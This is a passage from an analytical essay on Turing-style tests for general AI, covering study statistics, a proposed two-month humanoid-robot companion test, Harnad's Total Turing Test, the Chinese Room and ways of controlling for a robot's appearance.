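The data are therefore compatible with both a 36-point gap against the machine, which would mean judges are right about 68% of the time, and a 30-point gap in its favour. Segersven and Henttonen can fairly say that their prediction failed, but the experiment does not show that Finns cannot tell ChatGPT from a Finn. Even if judges could pick out the human 65% of the time, a study of this size would produce a significant result only about half the time.

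The usual criterion is also easier to pass in a small study. With four judges, even four correct verdicts would not be significant by an ordinary two-sided test, so every machine would pass. To avoid this, the experimenter can set the margin in advance and require the whole confidence interval to lie inside it. For a margin of 10 points, that takes about 385 judges if the measured difference is exactly zero, and more otherwise. The robot test would need roughly as many judges, each spending two months with a candidate, and half of the candidates would have to be human.

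Very large studies have the opposite problem. Wellyanto and colleagues cite an online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. At that size, a gap of well under one percentage point would be statistically significant, although no judge would notice it. A stated margin solves this problem too, because gaps that fall within it count as indistinguishable.

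Some of Jones and Bergen's results are weaker than others because they depend on a failure to find a difference. Among the students, Llama with the persona won 49 of 108 games, with a 95% interval from 36% to 55%. The lower end is no better than GPT-4.5's win rate without a persona, which nobody counts as a pass. GPT-4.5's 73% with the persona is much more secure because its win rate was significantly above half in both groups.

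In 23 of the question rounds in the Finnish study, judges took colloquial Finnish as the sign of a human. They were right in only 2 of these, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6, because the colloquial writer was usually the model. They did better when they probed for known weaknesses of language models. Judges who learned this would probably do better next time, so the result holds for Finnish judges with the beliefs about AI they had in May 2026.

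### Voices, and people the judge knows

Machines have done much worse in speech. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people talking with nine speech-to-speech systems, including voice versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They mixed these recordings with conversations between humans, and 397 people made 2,968 judgments about whether the second speaker was human. Human speakers were judged human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The rates for the nine systems ranged from 7% to 31%.

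The systems' replies made sense, and they kept track of what the other speaker had said almost as well as people do. They failed mostly because their rhythm, stress and emotion were unconvincing, and because they didn't say "um" or breathe audibly. The test was easier for the systems in some ways than a real conversation would be. Li and colleagues removed recordings in which a system said it was an AI, evened out the pauses, and left out many human conversations with interruptions, which the systems could not imitate. The judges also couldn't ask questions and only heard recordings, most of them under a minute long.

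They collected these verdicts by September 2025, and newer voice systems may do better. The result may also matter less for the robot test if appearance control includes disguising the voice, since that could hide a flat intonation. Timing and emotional tone would be harder to disguise.

All these judges were deciding whether a stranger was human, but after two months the robot would no longer be a stranger. Wellyanto and colleagues' Personal Imitation Game tests imitation among people who know each other. The judge chats by text for up to ten minutes with someone they know and with an impersonator, then has to say which is which.

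They first played it with ten groups of three friends, and the judge picked the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds. They then built an impersonator of the lead author from Gemini 1.5 Pro, using a personality questionnaire, a short autobiography and 434,085 messages from his conversations. In ten rounds, his friends and colleagues chose between this system and a real friend imitating him, and they picked the system seven times. When the system played against the lead author himself, they picked him in 13 of 20 rounds.

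Thirteen correct out of twenty isn't significantly different from chance, but the 95% interval for the judges' accuracy runs from 43% to 82%. Wellyanto and colleagues say that the study could have detected only large effects.

The players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules forbade unrelated personal questions, such as "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" That rule makes sense for a study of style and personality. But anyone who had spent two months with a robot would ask about shared experiences all the time, without meaning to test it.

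Converted to the same measure, the results look like this. A negative gap means that judges chose the machine more often than the human.

| Test | Machine | Time | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, 2024 | GPT-4 | 5 minutes | 13 |
| Jones and Bergen, 2026 | GPT-4.5, no persona | Up to 5 minutes | 28 |
| The same | GPT-4.5, persona | Up to 5 minutes | −46 |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | 30 to 100 minutes | 3 |
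| Li and colleagues | Best of nine speech systems | Mostly under a minute | At least 39 |
| Wellyanto and colleagues | Imitation of one man | Up to 10 minutes | 30 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because judges notice a given difference more easily when they see the human and the machine side by side, as they did in every test except the first and the speech test.

### From minutes to two months

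Suppose the machine has the same probability p of giving itself away on each day, regardless of what happened before. Its chance of getting through one day is 1 − p, and its chance of getting through n days is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance that the judge finds it out at some point is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Daily risk | After 7 days | After 30 days | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
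| 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% | 6% |
| 1% | 7% | 26% | 45% |
| 5% | 30% | 79% | 95% |

A machine that goes undetected on 99 days out of 100 would look flawless in an afternoon's test, but judges would detect it almost half the time over two months. To keep the total risk of detection over those two months to 5%, its daily risk could be at most about 0.09%, or one detection in more than a thousand days.

Judges would sometimes suspect real people too. If a judge has a 0.5% chance each day of wrongly deciding that a human companion is a machine, 26% of human candidates would fail over 60 days. A machine with a 1% daily risk of giving itself away would fail 45% of the time, which is 19 points worse than the humans. "Giving itself away" also has to mean that the judge reaches a settled conclusion. In Jones and Bergen's 2024 test, judges decided after five minutes that a third of the real people were machines.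 If judges made a final decision that way every day, few people would last a week.

The formula treats the days as independent, but they are not, partly because judges differ. Suppose one judge in five has a 5% chance each day of catching the machine, and the other four would never catch it because they never ask the right questions. The average risk on the first day is 1%, as in the middle row of the table, but after 60 days only 19% of the judges will have caught it. If a machine has fooled one judge for a month, that is partly evidence that the judge is one who would never catch it.

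Suspicion can also build up. Suppose the machine does something odd on 5% of days, and the judge overlooks the first two incidents but not the third. The machine can't fail on the first day. Its chance of having failed is 19% after 30 days and 58% after 60, so the second month is much riskier than the first. If the machine can learn, it may notice which remarks made the judge frown and avoid them, which would lower the risk over time. Some defects, however, are serious enough to give the machine away the first time they appear. A robot that remembers nothing from one day to the next will probably fail on the second morning.

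Experiments have found no clear effect of conversation length, but the conversations lasted only minutes. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, judges were slightly more accurate when games ran longer, though the trend was not significant. Judges could end a game early, so a short game may only mean that the judge felt sure. Jones and Bergen then ran 396 new games with Prolific participants, each lasting exactly 15 minutes, with a median of 22 messages. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5, won 59% of its games with the persona prompt, Llama won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. They conclude that the models still pass.

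Llama and ELIZA played in both versions, though, and both did worse in the longer one. Among Prolific judges, Llama had won 65% of the five-minute games and ELIZA 27%. Either drop could be due to chance, and the two sets of games had different participants, but both drops are in the direction we'd expect if more time helps judges.

Bouleimen and colleagues expected people to find longer Reddit discussions easier to classify, but found no significant effect. Accuracy was highest for discussions of eight comments and close to chance for those of sixteen, perhaps because readers lost concentration. The participants could only read the discussions, not ask questions. Hager and colleagues found no steady trend either, but they used conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, so their result is hardly independent evidence. The Finnish games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but everyone in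 them both asked and answered questions, and judges got through only about five questions on average.

Two hours a day with someone for two months comes to 120 hours, which is 480 times as long as Jones and Bergen's longest games, at 15 minutes. Different things also happen over that much time.

Memory is the obvious difference between a short test and a long one. A model's context can easily hold a 15-minute chat, or even two hours of talk, which is 18,000 words at an ordinary 150 words a minute. The Gemini model that Wellyanto and colleagues used could take in a million tokens at once. But 120 hours of talk is over a million words, and so well over a million tokens, without counting anything the robot sees, so the robot would need some way of deciding what to keep.

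Short tests also let a machine hide a bad memory. Segersven and Henttonen asked ChatGPT to write its own instructions for playing a human, and those instructions allowed it to forget details, answer evasively and change its mind a little. A human who did this for an hour would seem relaxed, but a friend who still gave vague answers about where they grew up after six weeks would seem to be hiding something.

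The judge also gets to know this particular companion and can notice when it acts out of character. Wellyanto and colleagues cite an experiment called the Individual Turing Test, in which current methods of imitating a person did far better with strangers than with people who knew the person being imitated. The robot's task is easier in one respect, since it can invent a character instead of copying an existing one, but it has to keep that character consistent. It also has to do what friends do, such as apologise for something it said last week or ask how the judge's job interview went.

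Over two months, a human companion would also learn the judge's card games, the neighbours' names and which stair creaks. A 15-minute test is too short for that, so its results can't show whether a machine could do the same.

### Two hours with an expert

Forecasters have had to define a long Turing test exactly, so that someone can later decide whether a machine has passed it. One question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, defines "long" as at least two consecutive hours of communication with the judges. Any format that allows natural language is acceptable. The judges and the human players must all be experts on contemporary AI and how it fails, and all must be trying to make the machine lose.

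These judges are much tougher than Prolific participants who have only eight messages to judge from. But the pass mark is surprisingly low. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least a fifth of the human players. With five humans and one machine, at least half the judges must rate the machine above at least one human.

If judges couldn't tell the machine from the humans, each would have a one in six chance of naming it as the least human. Under the Metaculus rule, the machine still passes if half of them name it. The other half of the votes would then be split among the five humans, an average of 10% each, so judges could name the machine five times as often as a typical human. A pass would mean that the machine sometimes fools experts, which would be impressive but far short of indistinguishability.

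Two hours is eight times as long as Jones and Bergen's longer games, and they suggest tests of an hour or more. But a two-hour test takes place in one sitting, so a machine can pass it without any lasting memory. The 30-minute test on MIRI's list has the same limitation. Ng's test runs for several days, so the candidate has to use what it learned on earlier days. Harnad's standard for the Total Turing Test is a lifetime. keepamovin's two months is a workable compromise, long enough for learning and forgetting to matter and short enough to run as an experiment.

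### Dinner, colds and power cuts

keepamovin wants two months in order to control for "edgecases". Not all of the odd situations that come up in that time have anything to do with intelligence.

Someone who lives with the robot will notice within a day or two that it never eats. That shows it isn't human, but it isn't evidence about what the robot can learn or do. We can check this by imagining a person with the same limitation. Some people take all their food through a tube, and nobody thinks them less intelligent for it. The same goes for never catching a cold when everyone else in the house has one, never needing sleep, or not bleeding from a cut. A robot could pretend to have a cold, but a good performance would be evidence that it knows about colds and can act, not that it is more able than a robot that stays well.

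If the judge falls ill, the robot has to notice that something is wrong, work out whether they need a doctor, and remember which medicine they have already taken. A person who couldn't do any of that would seem to lack an ability that most adults have. Power cuts, lost keys and a plausible stranger at the door asking for money also require judgement, because they are unpredictable and nobody can practise for all of them. A card game with house rules is also useful if the judge teaches it in the first week and plays it again in the fifth.

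Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, in which the model was fluent in climbing slang and facts but unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training. A clever person who had never climbed would have the same trouble. The failure is some evidence that the model lacked the experience of climbing, but hardly any evidence that it couldn't learn to climb, because it had not yet had the inputs that the learning definition requires.

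A machine can also give itself away by being too good. Judges in Jones and Bergen's games were often right when they took a player's ignorance as a sign of being human. Jones and Bergen delayed their machines' messages, and Wellyanto and colleagues made theirs type at 40 words a minute. keepamovin's rule that the robot must "play human" covers such giveaways, but a robot caught doing arithmetic too quickly has failed at acting human even though it can do the arithmetic.

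An experimenter could ask judges to explain their verdicts and set aside those based on missed meals. This would solve the problem only partly. Zhao and colleagues found that people explained their own choices more accurately than GPT-5 explained its own, but some judges in Jones and Bergen's study could only say that they could "just tell".

It would be better to prevent such cases by putting human candidates under the same restrictions, so that nobody eats in front of a judge. Suppose a machine has a 5% daily risk of exposure, and four of those five percentage points come from meals, colds and the like. Removing those situations would cut its chance of exposure over two months from 95% to 45%, without any change in what the machine can do.

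## Why the test uses a robot body

keepamovin doesn't explain in the comment why the test needs a humanoid robot. Never eating or catching a cold would give a machine away only if it had a body, so having the judge and the machine exchange messages for two months would have avoided the problem. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad makes the fullest argument for a robot body. His Total Turing Test requires a machine to match people in handling objects and living among others as well as in conversation.

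### Harnad's argument

Harnad (1991) argues in *Other Bodies, Other Minds* that we can't observe other people's experiences, so we credit them with minds because they behave much as we do. Harnad thinks it would be arbitrary to ask more of a machine. If people can't tell its behavior from a person's, they have no grounds for granting a mind to one and denying it to the other.

This is close to Turing's test, but Harnad adds a body because people do more than converse. They also recognise things, pick them up, sort them and find their way around, and a test that uses only typed messages leaves all of this out. *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick* (Harnad, 1992) gives the example of a pen-pal who receives a birthday letter with a flower in it. A human pen-pal can say what colour the flower is, but a computer that receives only the text can't, because its input doesn't include the flower.

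He also argues that a partial test lets in too many wrong models, because the less a model has to do, the more models will succeed. Suppose physicists only wanted laws of motion that fitted some movements of some objects. They could invent any number of them, but most would fail for the rest. Similarly, there are many ways to build something that plays chess, but few of them would also work for everything else that people do.

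Harnad's remaining premise is that words get their meaning from contact with things. A dictionary explains words with other words, so someone who knows no Finnish and has only a Finnish-Finnish dictionary can look up words forever without learning what any of them means. Harnad calls this the symbol grounding problem. He says a computer that only rearranges symbols is in the same position, and its messages have meaning only because people give them meaning when they read them. To ground its words, the machine would need to be able to pick out and handle the things they refer to.

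In *Other Bodies, Other Minds* he supports this with a remark about evolution. Many species can act on the world without language, but he knows of none that has language without being able to act.

### From toy models to molecules

In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, Harnad (2001) arranges the possible tests in a hierarchy. The lowest level is written with a small t, for "toy", and there is no T1.

| Level | What has to match a human | Example |
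|---|---|---|
| t1 | A fragment of human ability | A chess program |
| T2 | Everything people can do in words | A pen-pal who writes letters for a lifetime |
| T3 | Words, and everything people can do with their bodies | A robot that can also fetch and handle the things it writes about |
| T4 | All that, and the workings inside the body | A robot whose synthetic organs surgeons could swap with human ones |
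| T5 | All that, and the material | A being that engineers have built from real biological molecules |

Harnad explains why he stops at T3, the Total Turing Test, by asking readers to imagine nine close friends they have known for 40 years. They then learn that all nine are artificial. Three have only passed T3 and don't bleed when cut, three have reached T4 and bleed the wrong kind of blood, and three are physically just like us. Harnad asks which of them could safely lose their civil rights. He thinks nearly everyone will say none, which means that what is inside the friends doesn't affect the answer. Knowledge of the brain might still help engineers build a machine that passes T3.

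The border between T3 and T4 is vague. Harnad counts facial expressions as part of T3, and arguably blushing and widening pupils too. In keepamovin's test, the control for appearance would presumably remove blushing, which isn't an ability anyway.

The 40 years matter as well, because Harnad thinks the machine must be able to keep passing for a lifetime, with any judge. He dismisses counting the percentage of judges fooled as "numerology". In his view, a machine that can only get through an evening hasn't passed, just as a machine that can only jump or taxi along the ground isn't a plane. This is a reasonable goal, but nobody can watch a machine for a lifetime before reaching a verdict. Any real test takes a sample, and percentages help to show how much the sample proves. Harnad's demand for many judges is easier to meet, and it would improve keepamovin's test, since a single judge may never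 ask the right questions.

### The Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published a thought experiment that many people take as a refutation of the Turing test. Searle imagined a computer program that corresponds in Chinese so well that no Chinese speaker ever suspects it is a program. He then imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, in a room with the program written out in English as a book of rules. When Chinese messages come in, he follows the rules for handling the symbols and sends out the resulting replies. His correspondents believe he understands Chinese, but he doesn't understand any of the messages.

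The argument assumes that it makes no difference what runs a program. If running this program were enough to understand Chinese, anything that ran it would understand Chinese. Searle runs it and doesn't understand, so running it can't be enough. Normally nobody can find out from the inside whether a machine understands, but here Searle has taken the machine's place and can tell us.

Defenders of AI often reply that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rules, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Harnad finds this persuasive but admits it isn't a proof, since a second mind that understands Chinese might conceivably form in Searle's head.

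Harnad thinks the robot version escapes the argument because Searle can't take the place of a whole robot. If the ability being tested is seeing rather than understanding Chinese, the robot must have sensors that turn light into some other signal. If Searle receives only that signal, he isn't doing everything the robot does, so his seeing nothing doesn't show that the robot sees nothing. If he does the sensors' job by looking at the objects himself, then he sees them.

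Searle had already considered a robot, imagining himself in its control room, receiving codes from the cameras and sending codes to the motors without knowing what any of them meant. Schweizer (2012), in *The Externalist Foundations of a Truly Total Turing Test*, objects that the question was whether the robot understands Chinese, and Searle is only a component of the robot. If someone tells the robot in Chinese to raise its right hand and hop on its left foot, it does so, whereas Searle wouldn't know what to do if given the same instruction. His ignorance therefore doesn't show that the robot is ignorant too.

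These replies block Searle's argument without showing that the robot does understand. Harnad says that no test could guarantee that.

### Having a mind and having general ability

The Chinese Room is much less of a problem for a definition of AGI. Searle grants that the room's replies are as good as a Chinese speaker's, and disputes only whether it understands Chinese. The room would fail UltraSane's definition because it can't learn skills such as plumbing.

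Harnad wants to know whether a machine has a mind, meaning that it experiences something. The two Hacker News proposals are about the breadth of a machine's abilities, and a thing can have one without the other. Harnad believes that every animal with a nervous system has a mind, but a mouse's abilities are much narrower than ours. A machine that experienced nothing would still satisfy the learning definition if it could learn every human skill.

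Some of his premises still apply when the question is about ability. One is that people do more than converse, which matters even more when testing for AGI than when judging whether something has a mind. Letters alone might convince you that a pen-pal had a mind, but they can't show that the pen-pal could learn to solder a joint.

Harnad is trying to explain how minds work, so he worries that a partial test would let in wrong explanations. His warning applies to AGI for a slightly different reason. Someone looking for AGI doesn't mind how the machine works, but needs a test that excludes methods that succeed at one fragment of human ability and fail at the rest. A partial test can't exclude them.

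The robot body turns the question of grounding into a prediction that a judge could check. If skill with words depends on skill with things, a machine that has only read about kitchens should make mistakes when it has to cook in one. UltraSane's definition does not depend on whether the machine's words mean anything to it.

Harnad requires the machine to be indistinguishable from a person because nobody can observe a mind, so likeness to people is the only evidence available. That reason no longer applies when the test is for skill, because anyone can observe the results, such as whether a repaired pipe leaks.

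### Models that converse without a body

In 1991 Harnad found it hard to imagine that a machine could chat coherently about the world "till doomsday" without ever having encountered anything in it. By 2001 he was calling it a hypothesis that only a machine able to pass the robot test could pass the pen-pal test.

Language models are obvious evidence against it. GPT-4.5, which had never handled a physical object, was judged human more often than real people were in Jones and Bergen's five-minute conversations, and GPT-5 did the same in fifteen-minute ones. Harnad could fairly answer that T2 lasts a lifetime, so nothing has passed it yet, but he mostly doesn't make that argument.

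In *Language Writ Large*, a dialogue with ChatGPT, Harnad (2024) accepts that the system's performance surprised everybody but denies that it understands anything. He adds that nobody understands how it does so well, and guesses that language itself helps once there is enough of it. For example, the people who wrote the text had grounded their own words, and the structure of their writing may partly mirror the structure of what they were describing.

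More recently, in *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, Harnad says more bluntly that language models pass T2 by cheating. They have what he calls "crib notes", an enormous store of writing by people who have dealt with the world. He thinks Turing would also have dismissed this as cheating if he had considered it.

Whether a machine's earlier reading counts as cheating depends on the purpose of the test. A model that needs 100,000 times as many words as a child is a poor explanation of how children learn to talk. For AGI, the earlier reading matters only if it counts among the inputs that must be the same for the machine and the human.

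Harnad also explains how a machine could stop cheating. A learner grounds some words directly, through trial and correction, until it does the right thing with the right kind of object, such as eating one sort of berry and leaving another. It can then learn other words from definitions, just as someone who knows horses and donkeys can learn what a mule is from one sentence. Harnad cites research on dictionaries suggesting that as few as 1,000 directly grounded words might be enough to define all the rest. To learn those in keepamovin's two months, a robot would have to learn about 17 a day. It could get the remaining definitions from a language model, because the source of a definition doesn't have to be grounded as long as the learner is.

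Harnad says that grounding requires acting on things as well as sensing them, since a learner finds out which features matter by doing something with an object and seeing whether it was a mistake. Adding a camera to a chatbot would therefore not satisfy him. Many current models already accept pictures and could identify the colour of the flower from a photograph, but they would not have learned by acting on it.

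### Is the robot necessary?

The philosopher Larry Hauser objected in 1993 that Harnad had not justified the move from conversation to robots. Hauser argued that if conversation depends on robotic ability, as Harnad claimed, then conversing like a person is already good evidence of that ability, and it is unclear why anyone needs to build the robot. He also thought Harnad was inconsistent to say that no public test is evidence of consciousness while treating the robot test as better evidence than the conversational one. He thought Searle's argument worked just as well against robots.

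Harnad answers all three points in a footnote to the 2001 paper. A robot is easier to detect than a pen-pal because a judge has more behaviour to examine. He says that passing the test proves nothing about consciousness, although a noticeable difference from people could count against a machine. Searle's argument applies only to pure programs, and a pure program can't pass a test that requires a body. Harnad also accepts that conversation would be misleading if a program somehow managed to converse without grounding.

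That case was hypothetical in 2001, but language models have since made it real, at least for short conversations. This counts against Harnad's theory of language, but it supports his case for testing a robot and weakens Hauser's first objection where AGI is concerned. A chat would be enough to test physical skills only if good conversation guaranteed them. A model can discuss plumbing fluently without ever having held a spanner, so a judge has to test its physical skills separately.

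Schweizer argues, by contrast, that even the Total Turing Test is too easy. Part of his argument comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who held that the meaning of a word is not in the speaker's head. Most people can't reliably tell gold from minerals that look like it, but they still mean gold when they say "gold" because they have come across samples of the metal and belong to a community that includes experts. A new robot with English preinstalled has never encountered water and belongs to no community, so Schweizer doubts that its word "water" refers to anything. He allows that this might change after the robot has spent a long time among people, and two months of washing dishes with a judge would provide some of that time.

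Schweizer puts more weight on where language came from. Humans developed it from nothing, while the robot only fits into a culture that humans had already made. A chess program can beat the person who wrote it, but such programs didn't invent chess and couldn't have. So he proposes a "Truly Total Turing Test" for a whole type of machine. To pass, a community of these machines would have to start without language, as our ancestors did, and develop a language and culture comparable to ours. Intelligent Martians with their own civilisation would already have passed this test.

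This sets a standard no single person could meet. People learn to speak from others who already can, and a robot that does the same has had no unfair help. UltraSane's definition is about what a human can learn, so it doesn't require a machine to recreate civilisation. The full test would also be practically impossible to run, since the engineers would have to build the machines without using any human text. Individual people do invent games, though, so a judge could leave several robots with a box of odd objects and see whether they invent one worth playing.

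### What a judge can learn from a body

The clearest benefit of using a robot body is that the test can cover manual skill. A model can explain how to solder a joint because people have written explanations, but they have written little about the small corrections a plumber's hand makes. ARC-AGI-3 also hardly tests learning by watching a demonstration or practising a movement.

A body also tests perception in a way that conversation doesn't. When someone types "there's water under the sink", they have already noticed the water, realised that it matters and put it into words. The robot would have to do all of that itself. Schweizer describes two abilities that any competent speaker has and that a text conversation doesn't test: going from what they perceive to the right words, and from words to the right action. For example, a person can look at a pizza, a taco and a kebab and say that none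 of them is a hamburger, or walk to the nearest burger restaurant after being told where it is.

A robot body also lets the test cover timing. In ARC-AGI-3 nothing happens until the player moves, and in a chat window the machine can take any amount of time to reply. But a frying pan keeps getting hotter while the robot decides what to do, and someone playing the violin in an orchestra has to come in on the beat, because even a perfect note is a mistake if it comes two seconds late.

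Physical tasks are harder around other people. A robot that shares a kitchen has to hand over a hot cup with the handle facing the other person, and guess which way someone coming through the door is about to step. People can learn to do this without being told how, and would find it hard to describe. Two months of messages might show that a machine knows the rules of politeness, but wouldn't show whether it can move out of someone's way.

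A test without a body would leave out a large share of the skills covered by "any skill a human can". The body doesn't matter much to someone who only wants to know whether a machine could take over office work. Ng's test, in which candidates work through a computer, covers that better and costs less.

### A capable mind in a poor body

Suppose a robot knows how to make tea, but its fingers can't sense the cup slipping. It drops the cup, and the judge sees a clumsy machine. A person with numb hands would drop it too, and nobody would think them less intelligent. Paralysed people can have general intelligence even if they can't hold a cup.

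Harnad expected a similar objection about blind people, who have minds although they can't see. He replied that researchers should model the normal case before the exceptions. That may be a sensible order for research, but a test based on it would fail a machine whose only fault was a bad camera. Under the learning definition, a machine without usable hands doesn't fail for being unable to learn the violin, because it hasn't had the same inputs as a violin student. It can fail the robot test because of its hands, since a judge who sees it break too many cups will conclude that it isn't human.

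Videos of robots are little help in deciding whether a body is good enough. Michael Zillich, a roboticist who contributed to *Revisiting Turing and his Test* (Müller and Ayesh, 2012), complained that one robot could flip pancakes, another could fetch beer and a third could play pool, but nobody could say which was smarter. Each worked in its own set-up, with objects its designers had chosen to suit it. The PR2, the wheeled robot that fetched the beer, could not cross cables on the floor. Zillich wanted repeatable tests of basic survival skills, such as not falling downstairs and not running into mirrors.

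For keepamovin's test, an important measurement is how long the robot can work without anyone stepping in to help. Suppose, for illustration, that each hour of use brings a 2% chance of an obvious breakdown, such as freezing halfway through a step. The chance of getting through two months, or 120 hours of company, without a breakdown is

0.98¹²⁰ ≈ 0.09, or 9%.

For a 95% chance, the robot could break down only about once in 2,300 hours. None of this depends on how clever it is.

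The battery matters less if the judge only visits, because the robot can recharge afterwards. If the judge and the robot share a home, it has to recharge out of sight, perhaps at night when a person would be asleep. Limitations in its hands are harder to hide, because everyday tasks like buttoning a shirt or finding a light switch in the dark require fingers that can feel.

### Coffee, vacuum cleaners and clean plates

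Some physical tests don't require the machine to pretend to be human. The coffee test on MIRI's list is the best known. MIRI traces it to a 2012 paper by Goertzel and colleagues, who took the idea from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In 2007 Wozniak predicted that no robot would ever make coffee in a home it had not seen before. The robot has to recognise the coffee machine, work out what the buttons do and find the coffee in the cupboard. It doesn't have to look human, work at human speed or drink the coffee.

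The coffee test doesn't require a robot to pretend to be human, though one with poor hands would still fail. The test's main weakness is that it covers only one task. A company could train a robot on thousands of kitchens until an unfamiliar one contained few surprises, much as Google prepared its driverless car with detailed maps. A judge could make the test harder by keeping the coffee in an unexpected place, such as a biscuit tin, but a robot that found it and made the coffee would still have shown only that it was very good at that task.

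Zillich proposed giving each robot two scores. One is the share of attempts in which it completes the task. The other depends on how often judges think a human is driving it. The tasks get harder in stages, as the testers add closed glass doors, cables and people who refuse to move. Separate scores are useful because a robot might complete every task in a way that no person would. It could also do badly at a task that its body makes nearly impossible, and still do as well as a human driving the same robot.

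Zillich thought that, by the second score, the more advanced robot vacuum cleaners of 2012 already counted as intelligent at cleaning, since a person steering one would generally do no better. That is a fair way to judge a vacuum cleaner, but a tie with a human can mean little, because someone who can only roll around and suck up dust can't show what else they can do.

Jim Fan, who works on robots at Nvidia, has proposed a Physical Turing Test, which a machine passes if people looking at a finished job, such as a tidied room, can't tell whether a human or a machine did it. As in Turing's test, people try to tell human from machine, but they judge the work instead of the robot. The robot therefore doesn't have to imitate bodily functions such as eating and blushing, or pretend to have had a childhood.

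However, the standard is too easy to meet on a single job. A dishwasher meets it, because its plates look as if a careful person had washed them. To exclude such single-purpose machines, the test would have to require one machine to do many different jobs, including some that the judge makes up and teaches it on the spot.

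## Controlling for appearance

keepamovin wants the experimenter to control for appearance but doesn't say how. Plastic skin is only the most obvious giveaway. A judge could also notice a stiff face, a synthetic voice, a body that is far too heavy or an odd way of walking, and none of these says much about what the machine can learn.

Turing wrote in 1950 that no engineer or chemist claimed to be able to make a material that people couldn't tell from human skin. He thought someone might manage it one day, but saw little point in trying to make a thinking machine more human by "dressing it up in such artificial flesh". His game used typed messages to hide the machine's looks, so that it wouldn't lose for its inability to "shine in beauty competitions". The robot test can't hide that much, because the judge needs to see what the robot does with its hands.

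Most of the features that give a robot away combine looks with ability, so the experimenter has to separate the two:

| Feature | Looks, to remove | Ability, to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Shape and stiffness | Reacting to what someone has just said |
| Skin | Texture, warmth, blushing | Noticing a touch |
| Voice | The sound of it | Words and timing |
| Build | Height and weight | Choosing a suitable way to lift something |
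| Gait | How the legs swing | Getting out of someone's way |

A paralysed face or an artificial voice box doesn't make someone less intelligent, but someone who kept blocking the kitchen door would seem not to be paying attention. Gait is the hardest to classify, because people learn to walk, but a judge who sees a robot walk stiffly can't tell whether it learned badly or has poorly made knees.

### Robots that look almost human

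In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as the robots look more human, until they look almost human. Liking then drops sharply and recovers only when the likeness is nearly perfect. This proposed drop is known as the uncanny valley. In *Human-Robot Handshaking*, Prasad, Stock-Homburg and Peters (2021) treat both the valley and the idea that movement makes the drop worse as hypotheses. Experiments have given mixed results, and researchers don't agree on a cause.

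Even if the uncanny valley is real, it concerns how people feel about a robot, while the judge has to decide whether a companion is human. A judge can dislike a companion without doubting that it is human. Still, an uneasy judge might look harder for faults or cut conversations short, and a capable machine would then do worse because of its face.

In *Can machines think?*, the robotics researcher Strathearn warns that one slightly wrong eye movement can give away an otherwise realistic robot. He and his colleagues propose testing the eyes, mouth and other features separately, so that builders can find the fault. In their full test, the robot has to look real when still, then move naturally, then speak realistically, and finally respond to the world with convincing emotions. Strathearn expects features that pass separately to pass together if they suit the same body. That seems doubtful, because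 a realistic mouth and realistic eyes could still be half a second out of step in a smile. The order of the stages is also unhelpful for testing AGI, because a machine would need artificial flesh before anyone examined its intelligence.

A lifelike body can also make people too ready to take a robot for a human. On 5 November 2025 the Chinese carmaker XPeng presented a humanoid robot called IRON in Guangzhou. It crossed the stage so smoothly that people in the audience murmured that it was a woman in a suit, according to newmobility.news' *Xpeng cuts open Iron robot on stage* (2025). The next morning XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, released a video of the robot's insides, and that evening the company switched IRON on in front of an audience and cut open the covering of its leg, according to City News Service's *Too Human to Be a Robot*. Gordon (2025) also reported the cutting in *Fortune*.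 Dao Insights' *Chinese company creates humanoid robot so lifelike* dates it to 5 November and adds that some sceptics then claimed the suit held a person with an artificial leg.

The people who mistook IRON for a human saw it walk across a stage and couldn't ask it to do anything. Their mistake shows that a machine can walk like a person, at least briefly, which is very little of what an AGI would have to do. Opening the leg showed that the body was a machine, but a person in another room could still have been steering it, and that is the possibility a test for AGI has to rule out.

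XPeng has since moved away from the human look, showing a plainer IRON at its 2026 event. There, He said that dressing up the robot could block its sensors, dull its sense of touch and trap heat, according to BGR's *Xpeng's New Iron Humanoid Robot Isn't A Toy*. So artificial flesh that makes a robot look more human can also make it less able.

### Three ways to control for appearance

An experimenter could hide the candidate, build an android that looks human, or put the human and the machine in identical robots. In the last design, the human controls the robot remotely (teleoperation).

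| Design | What the judge can test | Main difficulty over two months |
|---|---|---|
| Screen or text channel | Words, and perhaps touch or recorded movement | Nobody can share a kitchen with a screen in the way |
| Lifelike android | Nearly everything, if the body is good enough | The skin, face and hands must never give it away |
| Same robot, human or AI driving | Whatever the robot's body can do | One operator has to drive it every day |

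The android seems closest to what keepamovin had in mind, since the judge is supposed to believe that the robot is human. It is also the hardest to build. With identical robots, the judge can see that the body is artificial and has to decide who or what is controlling it.

### Hands in the dark

Hiding the candidate works well for a short test of one ability. In two experiments that Prasad and colleagues review, participants shook hands with a robot arm that ended in a rod. They couldn't see the arm because they wore a blindfold in one experiment and a virtual-reality headset in the other. The headset showed a human figure in a bar offering a hand, and headphones played bar noise in both experiments.

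Each participant shook hands six or seven times with each of three controllers: a person operating the arm, a basic algorithm, and a better one that estimated whether the participant was leading or following and adapted to it. They rated each from 1 (like a robot's handshake) to 10 (like a human's).

| Controller | Blindfold | Headset |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Adaptive algorithm | 5.9 | 5.3 |
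| Basic algorithm | 3.3 | 3.0 |

Even with a person in control, the handshake scored 3.2 points below the top of the scale, probably because of the rod. Replacing the person with the adaptive algorithm lowered the score by only another 0.9 or 1.5 points. The algorithm therefore did quite well compared with a human using the same arm, although its score looks mediocre against a perfect one.

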